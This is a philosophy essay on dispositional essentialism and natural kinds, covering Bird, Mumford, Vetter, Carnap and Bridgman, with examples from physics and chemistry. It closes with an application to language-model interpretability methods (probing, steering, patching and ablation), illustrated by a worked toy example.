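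So Bird can answer the objection that monism leaves properties indistinguishable, provided that the pattern is asymmetric and has no duplicates. This doesn't answer the objection that monism leaves them without natures. That second objection doesn't refute monism, and Ingthorsson doesn't claim that it does, because a monist can insist that a fundamental property's place in the pattern is all the nature it has, though graph theory gives no reason to believe this.

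The surviving objection applies only if all properties are purely dispositional. If distance and duration have natures of their own, the regress stops. Charge is then a disposition to exert forces, a force is a disposition to accelerate things, and we can describe acceleration in terms of distances and times. Lowe recommended stopping the regress with properties that are not powers, and Yates allows qualities such as shape to help individuate powers. Under either proposal, Bird would have to give up his monism, but not the claim that charge has a dispositional essence. The objection matters even less for salt, because a chemist can say what it is for a solid to dissolve, and measure how much has dissolved, without first saying what solubility is.

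## From properties to kinds

In a town where every wedding ring is gold, every wedding ring is malleable, meaning it is disposed to change shape under pressure without breaking. It doesn't follow that malleability is even part of what makes something a wedding ring. Couples elsewhere marry with tungsten carbide rings, which crack under enough pressure. So someone can know what malleability is, and know that everything in a class is malleable, without knowing what makes something a member of that class.

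Bird's account of charge leaves the same gap for electrons. Even if negative charge has the dispositional essence Bird describes, and every electron is negatively charged, charge might be incidental to being an electron, as malleability is to being one of the town's wedding rings. To conclude that being an electron consists partly in being disposed to repel other electrons, we also need the premise that nothing could be an electron without negative charge.

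In *Natural Kind Essentialism*, Tahko accordingly separates dispositional essentialism, which concerns properties, from the view that the members of a kind share an essence, and separates that view from the claim that an individual belongs to its kind essentially. A nucleus of carbon-14 has six protons and eight neutrons. When it decays, one neutron turns into a proton, and the result is nitrogen-14, with seven of each. If the same nucleus survives this change, having six protons was not essential to it, though it is still required for being carbon. The missing premise can therefore be true even if nothing belongs to its kind essentially. Settling whether a charged thing has its charge essentially, which Bird's 2007 book leaves open, would not supply the premise either.

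Usage doesn't establish the premise, even for electrons, where it sounds obvious. In 1933, Carl Anderson reported a particle like the electron but with positive charge in a paper called "The Positive Electron". Physicists now call the particle a positron, but they could have gone on using "electron" for both.

### Ellis's essences and Mumford's doubts

Brian Ellis builds a general theory on this premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the essence of a kind, on this theory, as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. According to the University of St Andrews' *Ellis The philosophy of nature Handout 2* (2016), Ellis distinguishes fixed kinds from variable ones. The members of a fixed kind, such as copper atoms, can't lose or vary the properties that belong to the kind. Variable kinds occur at higher levels of complexity, and their members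 have causal powers that can change.

Ellis and Lierse (1994) also apply the idea to processes in *Dispositional Essentialism*. They hold that a process belongs to a given natural kind only if it genuinely displays the right disposition. This would exclude mimics, such as the breaking of the iron pot with the grenade attached.

Mumford (2005), in *Kinds, essences, powers*, replies that people can believe in natural kinds and causal powers without believing that kinds have essences. He thinks Ellis is asking for something close to the view of Kripke and Hilary Putnam, on which water is necessarily H2O. In Tahko's reconstruction, the argument for this view combines the chemists' discovery that water is H2O with the claim that "water" and "H2O" each name the same substance in every possible world. But this depends on the assumption that samples with different microstructures can't be the same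 substance. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes hold a liquid superficially identical to water but with a different molecular structure, XYZ, and he expected readers to deny that it is water. Readers who deny that it is water are already sorting substances by microstructure, so their verdict is not an independent reason to sort them that way. Mumford cites Nathan Salmon, who had shown that no valid argument derives the essences of things from how words refer.

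The remaining argument for essences is that they bring benefits, such as necessary laws and a solution to the problem of induction, which is what justifies inferences from past cases to future ones. Mumford objects that these look like assumptions of Ellis's theory, not results of it. His objection holds for induction. If a particle must repel electrons to be an electron, then all future electrons will repel each other, but a physicist would still have to infer from past cases that the next particle to leave the source will be an electron. Bird derives necessary laws from potencies without mentioning kinds. Mumford concludes only that nobody has given a good reason to believe in kind essences.

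### The electron and the muon

An electron and a muon have the same charge and spin, but the muon's mass is about 207 times the electron's. An electric field of one newton per coulomb exerts the same force on both, but the electron accelerates at about 1.76 × 10¹¹ m/s² and the muon at about 8.5 × 10⁸ m/s². If both enter a magnetic field at the same speed, the muon moves in a circle about 207 times as wide. If a muon replaces the electron in a hydrogen atom, its average distance from the nucleus is about 1/186 of the electron's. The muon can also decay into an electron and two neutrinos, whereas there is no lighter charged particle for the electron to decay into.

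These differences all depend on mass. If inertial mass is a disposition to accelerate in response to a force, one difference in disposition is enough to separate two kinds.

But not every such difference separates kinds. Two silver atoms with opposite spins will move apart in an uneven magnetic field, and both are silver. Even a difference in mass usually doesn't matter, since a one-kilogram bag of salt and a two-kilogram bag contain the same substance. Mass matters for the electron and the muon because all electrons have one mass and all muons another, and physicists have found no particle with the same charge and spin and a mass in between. A physicist can therefore infer from such a particle's mass how it will behave in many experiments, but can infer very little from the weight of a bag of salt.

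Separate accounts of charge and mass also don't explain why a particular charge occurs with a particular mass. Tahko, following David Oderberg, calls this the unity problem. A kind is a combination of properties, and most conceivable combinations never occur. Chakravartty has suggested that for fundamental kinds such as the electron, the combination of mass, charge and spin is a brute fact. If so, dispositional essentialism can describe each property of such a kind but can't explain why the kind exists.

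### Kinds above fundamental physics

Most of the kinds that scientists posit are not fundamental, and Bird came to think that philosophers had stretched the theory of powers too far by applying it beyond the fundamental. His 2016 paper *Overpowering* dismisses the wider uses of powers as "moonshine" but allows that the theory may still succeed for fundamental properties. In *Limitations of Power*, he traces the mistake to a confusion of powers with dispositions. A power has its causal role in every possible world, but a cup can be disposed to break when dropped even if this depends on laws that could have been different.

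As part of his argument, Bird lists scientific properties that he thinks have no fixed causal role, including being aromatic, being covalent and being leukopenic (short of white blood cells). Mumford replies that the listed properties are of different sorts. "Aromatic" is like "coloured", in that only its more specific forms come with definite powers. Benzene and naphthalene are both aromatic, but at room temperature benzene is a liquid and naphthalene a solid. Covalence is a better candidate for a property with a fixed causal role, because covalent bonds form and break in ways that other bonds don't. Mumford doubts that anything could be covalent without being disposed in those ways. He also doubts that leukopenia and epilepsy could exchange all their symptoms and remain the same conditions.

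Mumford's main argument is that a property would be useless for prediction unless its causal role were fixed at least in our world. This seems right, but Bird can accept it. A doctor who expects a leukopenic patient to catch infections relies on how bodies behave under the actual laws, not on what leukopenia would do under different ones. Mumford insists on powers in the full sense mainly because he thinks that causes produce their effects, and that nobody would be a genuine agent if actions merely followed intentions without being produced by them. That may be a good reason to believe in powers, but classifying things by what they do requires only dispositions in the sense that Bird doesn't dispute.

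When Bird wrote directly about kinds, he approached them largely through other questions. In 2011, he and Katherine Hawley proposed that a kind is a complex universal, roughly a single property built out of several others. In 2018 he set out a scale of views about kinds, from less to more committed. *An Ontology of Weak Entity Realism for HPC Kinds* adapts this scale and defends a position near the less committed end. In this view, natural kinds exist, but they don't have mind-independent essences, and they aren't complex universals or anything else that only metaphysicians posit. The paper rejects complex universals because they complicate the theory and explain little. All of these positions are compatible with Bird's theory of charge, which is further evidence that the theory of potencies doesn't settle what kinds are.

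### Clusters and causal networks

House sparrows mostly share a size, a song and a pattern of plumage, but none of these traits is required. A sparrow with white patches, for example, is still a sparrow. Richard Boyd's theory fits such cases because it treats a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together, as interbreeding and shared development do for sparrows. Philosophers call it the homeostatic property cluster theory, after the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. Boyd includes causes because he thinks people can't predict or explain successfully unless their categories fit the causal structure of the world.

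The theory explains why a cluster can support inferences without an essence, but it works badly for the kinds that philosophers cite most often. Tahko points out that the atoms of an element are alike because they share an atomic number, which is a property, not a mechanism. Electrons fit the theory even less well, since there is no evidence that anything causes their charge to accompany their mass.

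Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, raises two further objections. In many cases the properties belong together because of a function or a relation, and nothing involved deserves to be called a mechanism. The properties also needn't be in equilibrium, because separate causes can repeatedly produce the same combination. Impact craters, for example, resemble one another because separate impacts have similar effects, and nothing maintains a crater's shape afterwards. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, also consider kinds that aren't in equilibrium. A homeorhetic system tends to return to a path of change instead of a fixed state, and their cases include cancer and the rise and fall of nations.

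Khalidi instead describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks". A kind is a property, or a combination of properties, with systematic causal connections to others. Gold atoms have 79 protons. This number determines how their electrons are arranged, and the arrangement gives gold its colour and its resistance to corrosion. We can identify the kind with the atomic number alone, or include some of the properties that follow from it. Electrons fit this account better than they fit Boyd's, because it doesn't require anything to connect their mass with their charge. The combination of the two only needs systematic causal connections to other properties, and it has many.

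Unlike most essentialists, Khalidi allows a kind's properties to form a loose cluster and to be functional or relational. He doesn't require them to be microscopic or claim that they belong to the kind in every possible world. His candidates for real kinds also include things that people make, such as synthetic chemicals, engineered organisms and artificially intelligent systems.

However, the account seems to count too many classes as kinds. Having a mass of one kilogram has systematic effects, since anything with that mass stretches a given spring by the same amount, but the class of one-kilogram things isn't normally considered a kind. Khalidi could reply that a property makes a better kind the more connections it has. Gold and the class of one-kilogram things would then differ only in degree, which is plausible but leaves no sharp boundary between kinds and other classes.

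Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau instead give a kind an essence without making that essence a disposition. They identify it with a single property that explains the kind's other shared properties, as atomic constitution explains the shared features of samples of gold. On their view, H2O would still be water under other laws, even if it had none of water's familiar features. A dispositionalist would probably deny this. But H2O has those features under the actual laws, so both sides would classify every real sample the same way.

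### How much of a kind is up to us?

Chakravartty, in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, agrees with Khalidi that successful inference is the mark of a genuine kind. Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon had objected that biologists often classify species by ancestry. When a volcano divides a population, the two halves may count as different species even though their members are still very similar. Chakravartty answers that ancestry supports inferences too, because knowing that organisms descend from a particular ancestor helps biologists explain how groups are related and how selection has shaped them.

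But Chakravartty thinks that this emphasis on inference undermines realism about kinds, the view that the categories themselves exist whether or not anyone thinks they do. If categories are accepted because they help people infer things, their boundaries may depend partly on what people want to infer. Someone can accept this and still be a realist about what underlies the categories.

Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023) argues that classifications guided by our interests need not be merely conventional. American and British butchers cut up a cow differently, and neither way is naturally correct. But when people are interested in finding the real divisions in a domain, their interest doesn't make those divisions any less real.

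The history of acids suggests that each of them is partly right. Under one definition, an acid is something disposed to give up hydrogen ions (protons). Hydrogen chloride and acetic acid both do this, though their molecules are quite different. Under a broader definition, an acid is something disposed to accept a pair of electrons, so boron trifluoride counts as an acid although it has no hydrogen ions to give up. Chemists don't decide how boron trifluoride reacts with ammonia, but they do partly decide whether to group it with hydrogen chloride, depending on which reactions they are trying to explain.

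### Sameness of causal profile

A weaker thesis than Ellis's survives these objections: for the purposes of a theory, two things belong to the same kind if and only if they share, under the actual laws, the causal profile that the theory ascribes to members of that kind. This profile consists of what tends to cause such things and how they would respond to a range of stimuli, in background conditions that the theory specifies.

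The case for this view starts from the fact that people posit theoretical kinds to explain and predict. If two things would respond alike across the whole range, any prediction of the theory that holds for one holds for the other, and putting them in different kinds would gain nothing. If they would respond differently somewhere in the range, a prediction that is right for one will be wrong for the other, so they shouldn't be in the same kind. This reasoning doesn't assume that the properties involved are potencies, that the kind would have the same profile under other laws, or that its members couldn't have belonged to another kind. Bird, Mumford and people who believe in quiddities can therefore all accept it.

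The thesis is meant for kinds that a theory introduces because of what their members do. Kinds that depend on ancestry need a different account. For example, members of the two populations that the volcano divided may have the same causal profile and still belong to different species, because a particular past event separates the species. Mumford's remarks about dinosaurs also imply that ancestry-based kinds need a different account.

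The range of stimuli also has to be neither too narrow nor too wide. If it includes only stretching, rubber bands and steel wires share a profile, although warming them under a load has opposite effects. If it includes everything that could happen to a thing, no two grains of salt are of the same kind, since they differ slightly in mass and shape. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, freezes at 3.8 °C instead of 0 °C. It can count as water in a lesson on chemical formulas and as a different substance in nuclear reactor design. In each case the theory fixes the range, and whether two samples match is then a matter of fact.

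Background conditions matter just as much. Tahko discusses the crystallins, proteins that help to form the lens of the eye and act as enzymes elsewhere in the organism. A biologist who looked only at what the protein was doing in each place might conclude that there were two kinds of protein. But if molecules from the two tissues could swap places and do each other's jobs, they have the same causal profile and belong to one kind that does different things in different settings. To find this out, the biologist has to know what each molecule would do in the other's place.

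## Does each test define its own kind?

A carpenter finds the length of a table by laying a ruler along it repeatedly and counting. A surveyor finds the distance across a valley by measuring a short baseline with a tape, sighting a point on the far side from each end, and calculating the distance from the angles. The physicist Bridgman (1927) argued in *The logic of modern physics* that, strictly speaking, they are using two different concepts, though most people would say that both have measured a length. For Bridgman, the concept of length is the set of operations used to measure it, so a different set of operations gives a different concept, which should have its own name. The ruler gives "tactual" length and the sighting gives "optical" length. Timing a light signal would give a third concept, and observatories use this method to measure the distance to the Moon, by bouncing a laser pulse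 off reflectors there.

If the same is true of kinds, every new test introduces a new kind, which is the test-defined reading. Bridgman had practical reasons for being so strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. The existing gauges broke down, and he had to devise new ones. He had also learned from Einstein's theory of relativity what could go wrong when physicists use a concept without saying how to apply it. They had assumed that whether two distant events are simultaneous doesn't depend on who observes them. Einstein specified a way to check, and found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving.

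Bridgman allowed physicists to keep one name for two procedures that give the same numbers wherever both work, but he thought this was only a convenience, because more accurate experiments might one day reveal a difference. This is a reasonable warning about evidence, but it less clearly supports a view about what concepts are. Carl Hempel objected that, on Bridgman's view, science would end up with endlessly many concepts of length and temperature, and could never give a simple, unified account of anything.

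Operations are also hard to count. Bridgman notes that a full description of measuring with a ruler would include the ruler's temperature and its exact path from each position to the next. Someone measuring a moving streetcar might run and jump on from behind, or let the car pick them up from in front. Physicists ignore such details because, as far as they can tell, the details don't affect the result. So Bridgman already treats many physically different procedures as one operation because their results agree. If agreement is a good enough reason for the streetcar, it is hard to see why it could never be one for the ruler and the surveyor's instrument. The surveyor relies on more assumptions, such as that light travels in straight lines, but this only means we need more evidence. Bridgman himself later said that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far" when taken out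 of context.

### Carnap's rules and the second test

Carnap called his rule for "soluble" a reduction sentence. In symbols it is

∀x∀t [W(x, t) → (S(x) ↔ D(x, t))],

where W(x, t) means that x is in water at time t, S(x) that x is soluble, and D(x, t) that x dissolves at t. The rule is as silent about Carnap's own example, a wooden match that burnt up without ever touching water, as it is about a dry grain of salt. Carnap therefore adds a law that samples of one substance are either all soluble or all insoluble. Other pieces of wood don't dissolve, so the match was insoluble.

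This still leaves out substances that nobody has ever put in water. Suppose a laboratory makes a gram of a new compound, and a fire destroys it before anyone wets it. Unless some further law covers the case, Carnap has to say that the word "soluble" has no meaning yet for this compound. A dispositionalist would say that the compound either was soluble or wasn't, borderline cases aside, even if nobody ever finds out which. On this view, any disposition to dissolve belonged to the compound, and a test would only have triggered it. This fits better with how chemists talk, since they can sensibly wonder whether the lost compound would have dissolved. But the dispositionalist needs the word "would", which Carnap was trying to do without.

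Carnap's treatment of properties with several tests is more helpful. People can measure an electric current by the heat it produces in a wire, by how far it turns a magnetic needle, or by how much silver it deposits from a solution. Carnap gives each method its own reduction sentence. Let C be the property, T₁ and T₂ two tests for it, and R₁ and R₂ their positive results:

1. T₁ → (C ↔ R₁)
2. T₂ → (C ↔ R₂)
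3. Therefore (T₁ & T₂) → (R₁ ↔ R₂)

Line 1 on its own is only a decision about how to use a word, so no experiment could refute it. But line 3, which doesn't mention C, is the claim that the results will match whenever someone runs both tests, and this could be false. So anyone who says that two tests detect one property is making a claim about the world, whereas someone who gives each test its own property makes no such claim.

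Physicists made this claim when they redefined the ampere. From 1908 to 1948, the international standard for one ampere was the current that deposits 1.118 milligrams of silver per second. Its replacement defined the ampere by the force between two parallel wires. The two standards differed by about 0.015 per cent, and physicists concluded that the silver standard had been slightly off, not that there were two kinds of current.

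### One charge, endlessly many forces

A property can have several tests, and a single disposition such as charge can have infinitely many stimuli. Coulomb's law gives the force between two small charged objects as F = kQq/r², where Q and q are the charges, r is the distance between them, and k is about 8.99 × 10⁹ N·m²/C². Charges of 1 and 2 microcoulombs repel each other with about 1.8 newtons at 10 centimetres and about 0.45 newtons at 20 centimetres. The 1-microcoulomb object has a different pair of stimulus and manifestation for each distance and each value of the other charge, but the object itself doesn't change.

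Vetter (2013), in *Multi-track dispositions*, argues that any disposition whose stimulus comes in degrees is infinitely multi-track, including everyday ones such as fragility. She calls a disposition single-track only if one conditional is true of everything that has it and covers every case in which it manifests, leaving aside finks and masks. Suppose one fragile vase breaks under any blow of at least 5 newtons, and a more delicate one breaks under any blow of at least 1 newton. "It would break if struck with at least 5 newtons" is true of both vases, but it doesn't cover the delicate one breaking under a blow of 2 newtons. "It would break if struck with at least 1 newton" covers that case but is false of the sturdier vase, which survives a blow of 3 newtons. Vetter argues that no choice of threshold avoids the problem.

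Bird accepts that charge has many such pairs, but thinks this makes it less than fundamental. He calls a disposition pure if a single stimulus and a single manifestation characterise it. He says an impure disposition is really a conjunction of pure ones, which are closer to being fundamental. In the example, the fundamental properties would include the disposition to exert 1.8 newtons at 10 centimetres from a charge of 2 microcoulombs, the disposition to exert 0.45 newtons at 20 centimetres from it, and so on without end.

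Vetter argues that this undermines Bird's account of laws. On that account, a regularity is a law if it follows from the essence of a fundamental property. The essence of each pure disposition implies only a narrow statement about one force at one distance. Coulomb's law doesn't follow from any single one of these essences, so on Bird's account it isn't a law. It does follow from all of them together, but Bird had objected to regularity theories that a collection of instances can't explain its members. By the same reasoning, a conjunction of pure dispositions can't explain why infinitely many separate dispositions all fit an inverse-square rule, so their doing so would be an extraordinary coincidence.

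Vetter adds that the rival theories handle this problem better. Armstrong, for example, can say that a further relation of necessitation connects all the narrow laws. This may not explain much, since it seems to repeat the original move one level up, but his theory at least allows it. Bird's conjecture that truly fundamental laws contain no constants like k wouldn't help, because the same problem arises for any law that contains multiplication or division, and it is hard to imagine fundamental physics without those.

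Vetter thinks the natural solution is to reverse Bird's order and treat the general disposition as basic. Charge is then one property whose nature is to produce forces according to a formula, and the narrow dispositions follow from having it. This seems right, because a property can have a long description without being complex. The rule "double the number" yields infinitely many pairs, such as 1 and 2 or 2 and 4, but nobody would call it an infinite conjunction of smaller rules.

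The solution requires changes to Bird's theory. His schema has separate slots for the stimulus and the manifestation, and in Coulomb's law, filling them separately loses the correlation between the two. A dispositionalist also has to say how charge is related to the narrow dispositions. Charge can't be related to them as red is to crimson and scarlet, because a charged object has all the narrow dispositions at once, while nothing can be both crimson and scarlet all over.

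In her 2013 paper, Vetter goes further and drops stimuli from the nature of dispositions. On her view, things count as fragile because they can break easily, however that happens. Bird replies with the example of a champagne glass packed in polystyrene and kept in a guarded, earthquake-proof vault. The glass is in no real danger of breaking, yet it is as fragile as ever. He thinks "easily" must mean "with little force", which brings the stimulus back. Vetter's paper contains the beginnings of an answer, which is to consider the glass in all sorts of surroundings, not only those similar to its actual ones. But to explain why a fragile glass breaks in more of these surroundings than a sturdy one, we would presumably have to mention force again.

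Bird's argument that we need stimuli to tell dispositions apart also applies to mass and charge, which both manifest as a force. Vetter can say that the manifestation of charge is conditional, a certain force if another charge is at a certain distance. Bird thinks that this reintroduces the stimulus. Who is right makes little difference to an experimenter, because on either view testing for charge means finding out how an object behaves near other charges.

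*Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* (2025) raises a harder question for Vetter, objecting that she never says under what conditions two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of a single one. For charge, a single formula makes the answer obvious. The answer is less obvious for mass, which *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* describes, following Mellor, as a multi-track property. Mass disposes a body to accelerate when pushed and to attract other bodies, two quite different responses that no single formula of Newton's covers. *Powerful properties and the causal basis of dispositions* suggests that one property of the object could unite such cases by helping to cause all the manifestations. If so, whether two tests belong together depends on whether the same property helps explain both results, and sometimes it does not.

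### Two tests for acids

In 1923, Johannes Brønsted proposed the narrower definition of an acid, as a substance that gives up a proton, and Gilbert Lewis (not the philosopher David Lewis) proposed the broader one, as a substance that accepts a pair of electrons. Hydrogen chloride is an acid on both definitions. When it reacts with ammonia, it gives up a proton, which bonds to the ammonia by sharing a pair of the ammonia's electrons.

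Boron trifluoride, which has no proton to give up, is an acid only on Lewis's definition. Its boron atom has six electrons in an outer shell with room for eight. The nitrogen atom in ammonia has a spare pair of electrons. When the two gases mix, the boron accepts a share in that pair, and the gases form a white solid.

The Brønsted and Lewis tests detect different properties, so Brønsted's test isn't simply missing some acids. The ability to release a proton and the ability to take in an electron pair have different explanations and support different predictions. Chemists can rank proton donors in water on a single scale of strength, but the order of Lewis acids depends on what they react with. For example, boron trifluoride binds dimethyl ether more strongly than borane does, whereas borane binds dimethyl sulfide more strongly. So in this case the tests divide the acids because of how the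 substances respond, and not merely because there are two procedures. Testing a powder in a beaker rather than with a mist, by contrast, reflects no difference in the powder itself.

The example also shows why it matters to separate a stimulus from an eliciting operation. Boron trifluoride, like hydrogen chloride, turns damp litmus paper red. But it does so by combining with the water on the paper to form a product that releases protons. Someone who relied on litmus would wrongly conclude that boron trifluoride itself donates protons.

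### When the task changes what is under study

Neuroscientists often have no definition as clear as Brønsted's. They use "spatial memory" for what rats do in mazes, what birds do when they return to their nests, and what London taxi drivers do without a map. To study it, a laboratory needs a task, with rules for what to present to the animal, what to measure, and what result counts as remembering. In the Morris water maze, a rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform, and the experimenter records how long this takes. If the rat always starts from the same place, it can learn a fixed route. If the starting place varies, it has to learn where the platform is in relation to the room. Damage to the hippocampal system impairs rats badly on the varied version and much less on the fixed one. Two laboratories could therefore both use the water maze to test "spatial memory" and study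 different abilities.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this is. Carl Craver expects researchers to correct their categories as they discover the mechanisms behind them. The history of memory research gives his view some support. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's medial temporal lobes in 1953, he could no longer form lasting conscious memories of events. But over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember doing it before. Researchers concluded that "memory" covered at least two capacities that depend on different parts of the brain.

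Sceptics answer that such corrections require more coordination than the field has. Laboratories define the same term differently and vary their tasks, and many care more about getting repeatable results than about whether the task captures the capacity they named. Review articles then combine the results and leave out the details of the tasks, which may be where the differences are. The sceptics seem right that a shared word is poor evidence of a shared kind. However, they claim only that two laboratories *may* be studying different phenomena, whereas an operationalist would have to say that any two laboratories with different tasks *must* be. The sceptics' worry makes sense only if something other than the task determines which phenomenon a laboratory is studying.

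### A working criterion

These cases suggest that two operations pick out the same kind when a single underlying property explains the responses to both and also predicts responses to new operations. Investigators can use this criterion to judge whether two tests have sampled the same causal profile, but sharing that profile is still what makes things members of one kind.

An underlying property need not be microscopic. If charge is fundamental, nothing lies beneath it, but it still passes the test. A physicist who measures a force of 1.8 newtons on an object 10 centimetres from a charge of 2 microcoulombs can calculate that the object has a charge of 1 microcoulomb. That single property explains why the force is 0.45 newtons at 20 centimetres. The physicist can also use it to predict the result of a quite different operation, placing the object in a uniform electric field of 100,000 newtons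 per coulomb, where it should experience a force of 0.1 newtons.

The criterion requires new predictions because it is too easy to invent a property that fits two results. Anyone can define "beaker-litmus power" as whatever makes a thing dissolve in a beaker and turn litmus red, but we can't use this definition to predict what the thing will do next. By contrast, Bridgman describes how physicists used X-rays to work out that the layers of atoms in a certain crystal are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres apart, which is far too small to measure with a ruler. From this distance and the crystal's density they calculated how much each atom weighs, and then correctly predicted the densities of other crystals containing the same atoms. Bridgman found this reassuring but still thought that the concept of length was changing. By the criterion, these successful predictions are good evidence that X-rays and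 rulers measure the same thing.

Mass shows why matching results aren't enough. Pushing a body and timing it measures its inertial mass, m_i, and weighing it measures its gravitational mass, m_g. In Newton's physics the body falls with acceleration (m_g/m_i) × g, where g is the same for everything at a given place. If the ratio is the same for all materials, everything falls alike in a vacuum. The MICROSCOPE satellite experiment found in 2022 that titanium and platinum fall alike to about one part in 10¹⁵. But Newton's theory doesn't explain the match, so for two centuries it could have been a coincidence between two properties. Einstein's general relativity does explain it, and the same reasoning led him to predict that clocks run more slowly lower down in a gravitational field, which experiments later confirmed. This explanation, more than the closeness of the match, made it reasonable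 to speak of one property.

The word "single" is one of several vague parts of the criterion. The proton that hydrogen chloride gives up itself accepts an electron pair, so a chemist could say that one general property, having room for an electron pair, explains the results of both acid tests. On this description, there is one broad kind with a narrower one inside it, and the criterion doesn't determine which to choose.

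Whether two tests identify the same kind also depends on which samples the investigators test. Among sugar cubes, dissolving in water and tasting sweet may both result from the same molecular structure, in which case the two tests identify one kind of substance. Among white powders in general they don't, because salt also dissolves, but for a different reason. A property is a stronger candidate for a kind the more new results it predicts, but there is no sharp line between weak and strong candidates.

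Sometimes nobody can carry out both tests on the same thing. Hofer-Szabó (2025), in *Operational equivalence and causal structure*, discusses two ways to measure whether a photon is vertically polarised, one with a polarising filter and one with a crystal that splits the beam. For photons in any given quantum state, both methods give a positive result equally often, so standard quantum mechanics treats them as measuring one quantity. But an experimenter can put only the filter or the crystal in the photon's path, and in most states nobody can predict the result for a single photon. So nobody can check whether a photon that passed the filter would also have given a positive result with the crystal. Hofer-Szabó argues that equal statistics don't justify treating the two as one quantity, and that theories of what lies behind the statistics can differ greatly depending on which measurements can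 be made together. Someone who applies the criterion could still accept a single quantity because quantum mechanics uses it to explain both sets of results and predict many others. But this explains how often a result occurs, and the criterion leaves open whether that is enough.

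## Applying the account to representations in neural networks

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. It has a series of layers, each of which uses numbers called weights to turn one list of numbers into another. Engineers set the weights through training and then usually leave them fixed. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at a given point while processing an input, so it varies with the input.

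Researchers can study a network by reading its activations or by changing them. Suppose a model processes "Anna wore a red scarf", followed by "The scarf was the same colour as a". A sensible next word is "tomato", or "blueberry" if the scarf was blue. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose the activation for "scarf" in the first sentence, halfway through the network, contains only two. On average they are (3, 1) for red scarves and (−1, −2) for blue ones.

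Adding (4, 3) to the blue average gives the red one. Dividing (4, 3) by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6). Researchers call an arrow like this a direction. We can score any activation along it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The red average scores 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3, and the blue average scores −2.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off activations. The simplest probe here would output "red" whenever the score is above 0.5, the midpoint between the two averages. Researchers train a probe on some sentences and test it on others, so it can't succeed by memorising. Attaching a probe doesn't change what the network computes.

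The other methods change an activation and then let the later layers run. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activation. Adding (4, 3) to the blue activation turns it into the red one, and the model should now be more likely to output "tomato". In patching, they replace the activation with one from another run, such as the run with the red scarf. When activations have only two numbers, this has the same result as steering. In a real network, patching also carries over whatever else the replacement activation contains, such as information about who is wearing the scarf.

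In ablation, researchers try to remove information, for example by setting the score to a neutral value. In this example, the neutral value is 0.5. Zero is on the blue side of that midpoint, so setting a red scarf's score to zero would make the activation slightly blue. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, therefore warn against assuming that zero means the absence of a representation.

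### Vehicle and content

A street map of Toronto is ink on paper that represents the layout of the streets. Philosophers call the ink and paper the vehicle of the representation and the layout its content. In the scarf example, the vehicle is a pattern of activations, and the content is presumably that the scarf is red. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern across many inputs, because a single activation is informative only by comparison with others. For example, we can't interpret a score of 3 until we know that blue scarves score about −2.

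Machine learning researchers often blur the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that they use "feature" for both. Many also call any activation a representation, whatever its role in the network.

One vehicle can have several contents. In Harding's example, a model has to fill in the missing verb in "The man with the children ___ at us". The same activations might carry information about which nouns are singular and about which noun is the subject. If researchers change the activations to remove the first kind of information, they might also disturb the second, so they couldn't tell from a change in the output which kind the model had been using.

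A dispositional account applies most directly to vehicles, because these are what have causes and effects inside the network. It is much less clear whether the account also covers contents.

### A colour direction as part of a disposition

Neither Mumford nor Bird is responsible for extending their accounts to neural networks. The extension requires only dispositions in the ordinary sense, not powers.

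The bearer of the disposition is the trained network with its weights fixed, rather than the activation. The activation (3, 1) is only a pair of numbers, and in another network the same pair might make a word about music more likely, or have no effect at all. What the pair does depends on the later layers, much as whether a key can open a door depends on the lock. The network also has its dispositions when nobody is running it, just as salt is soluble when dry.

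There are two types of stimulus. One is an input, such as a sentence about a red scarf, and the other is a direct change to an activation. The manifestation is a later activation or an output. If the direction (0.8, 0.6) works as the researchers suppose, the four operations should give these results:

| Operation | Stimulus | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | A sentence about a red scarf | A score of about 3 at "scarf" |
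| Steering | Adding (4, 3) to the activation for a blue scarf | "Tomato" becomes more likely |
| Ablation | Setting a red scarf's score to 0.5 | "Tomato" loses its advantage over "blueberry" |
| Patching | Replacing the activation for a blue scarf with one for a red scarf | "Tomato" becomes more likely |

The stimulus is the sentence, not the probe, which the investigator uses to record the response. Probing as an eliciting operation includes both presenting the sentence and recording the response.

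Probing and steering test different links in a causal chain. Probing tests whether sentences about red scarves produce a high score, and steering tests whether a high score makes "tomato" more likely. Either link could exist without the other. The network might compute a score that the later layers don't use, or researchers might get "tomato" by pushing the activation into a state that no sentence produces. The claim that both operations have found one representation of colour means that sentences about red scarves make "tomato" more likely by producing the same state that steering imitates. If the claim is true, probing samples the causes in that state's causal profile, and steering samples its effects.

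As with the cork in the tank, the results depend on background conditions. If the second sentence is about what the scarf cost, raising the colour score should make little difference, which would not be evidence against a colour representation. The size of the change matters too. Adding (4,000, 3,000) might make the model output nonsense, but so might any other change that large. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each intervention with changes in random directions, to separate a specific effect from general disruption.

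### Three kinds of sameness

Suppose a second team trains a probe on sentences about cars and gets the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers of the two teams' directions and adding the products gives their cosine similarity, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and a value of 0.96 means that the directions are about 16 degrees apart. This could mean at least three things, so it doesn't establish that the teams have found the same representation.

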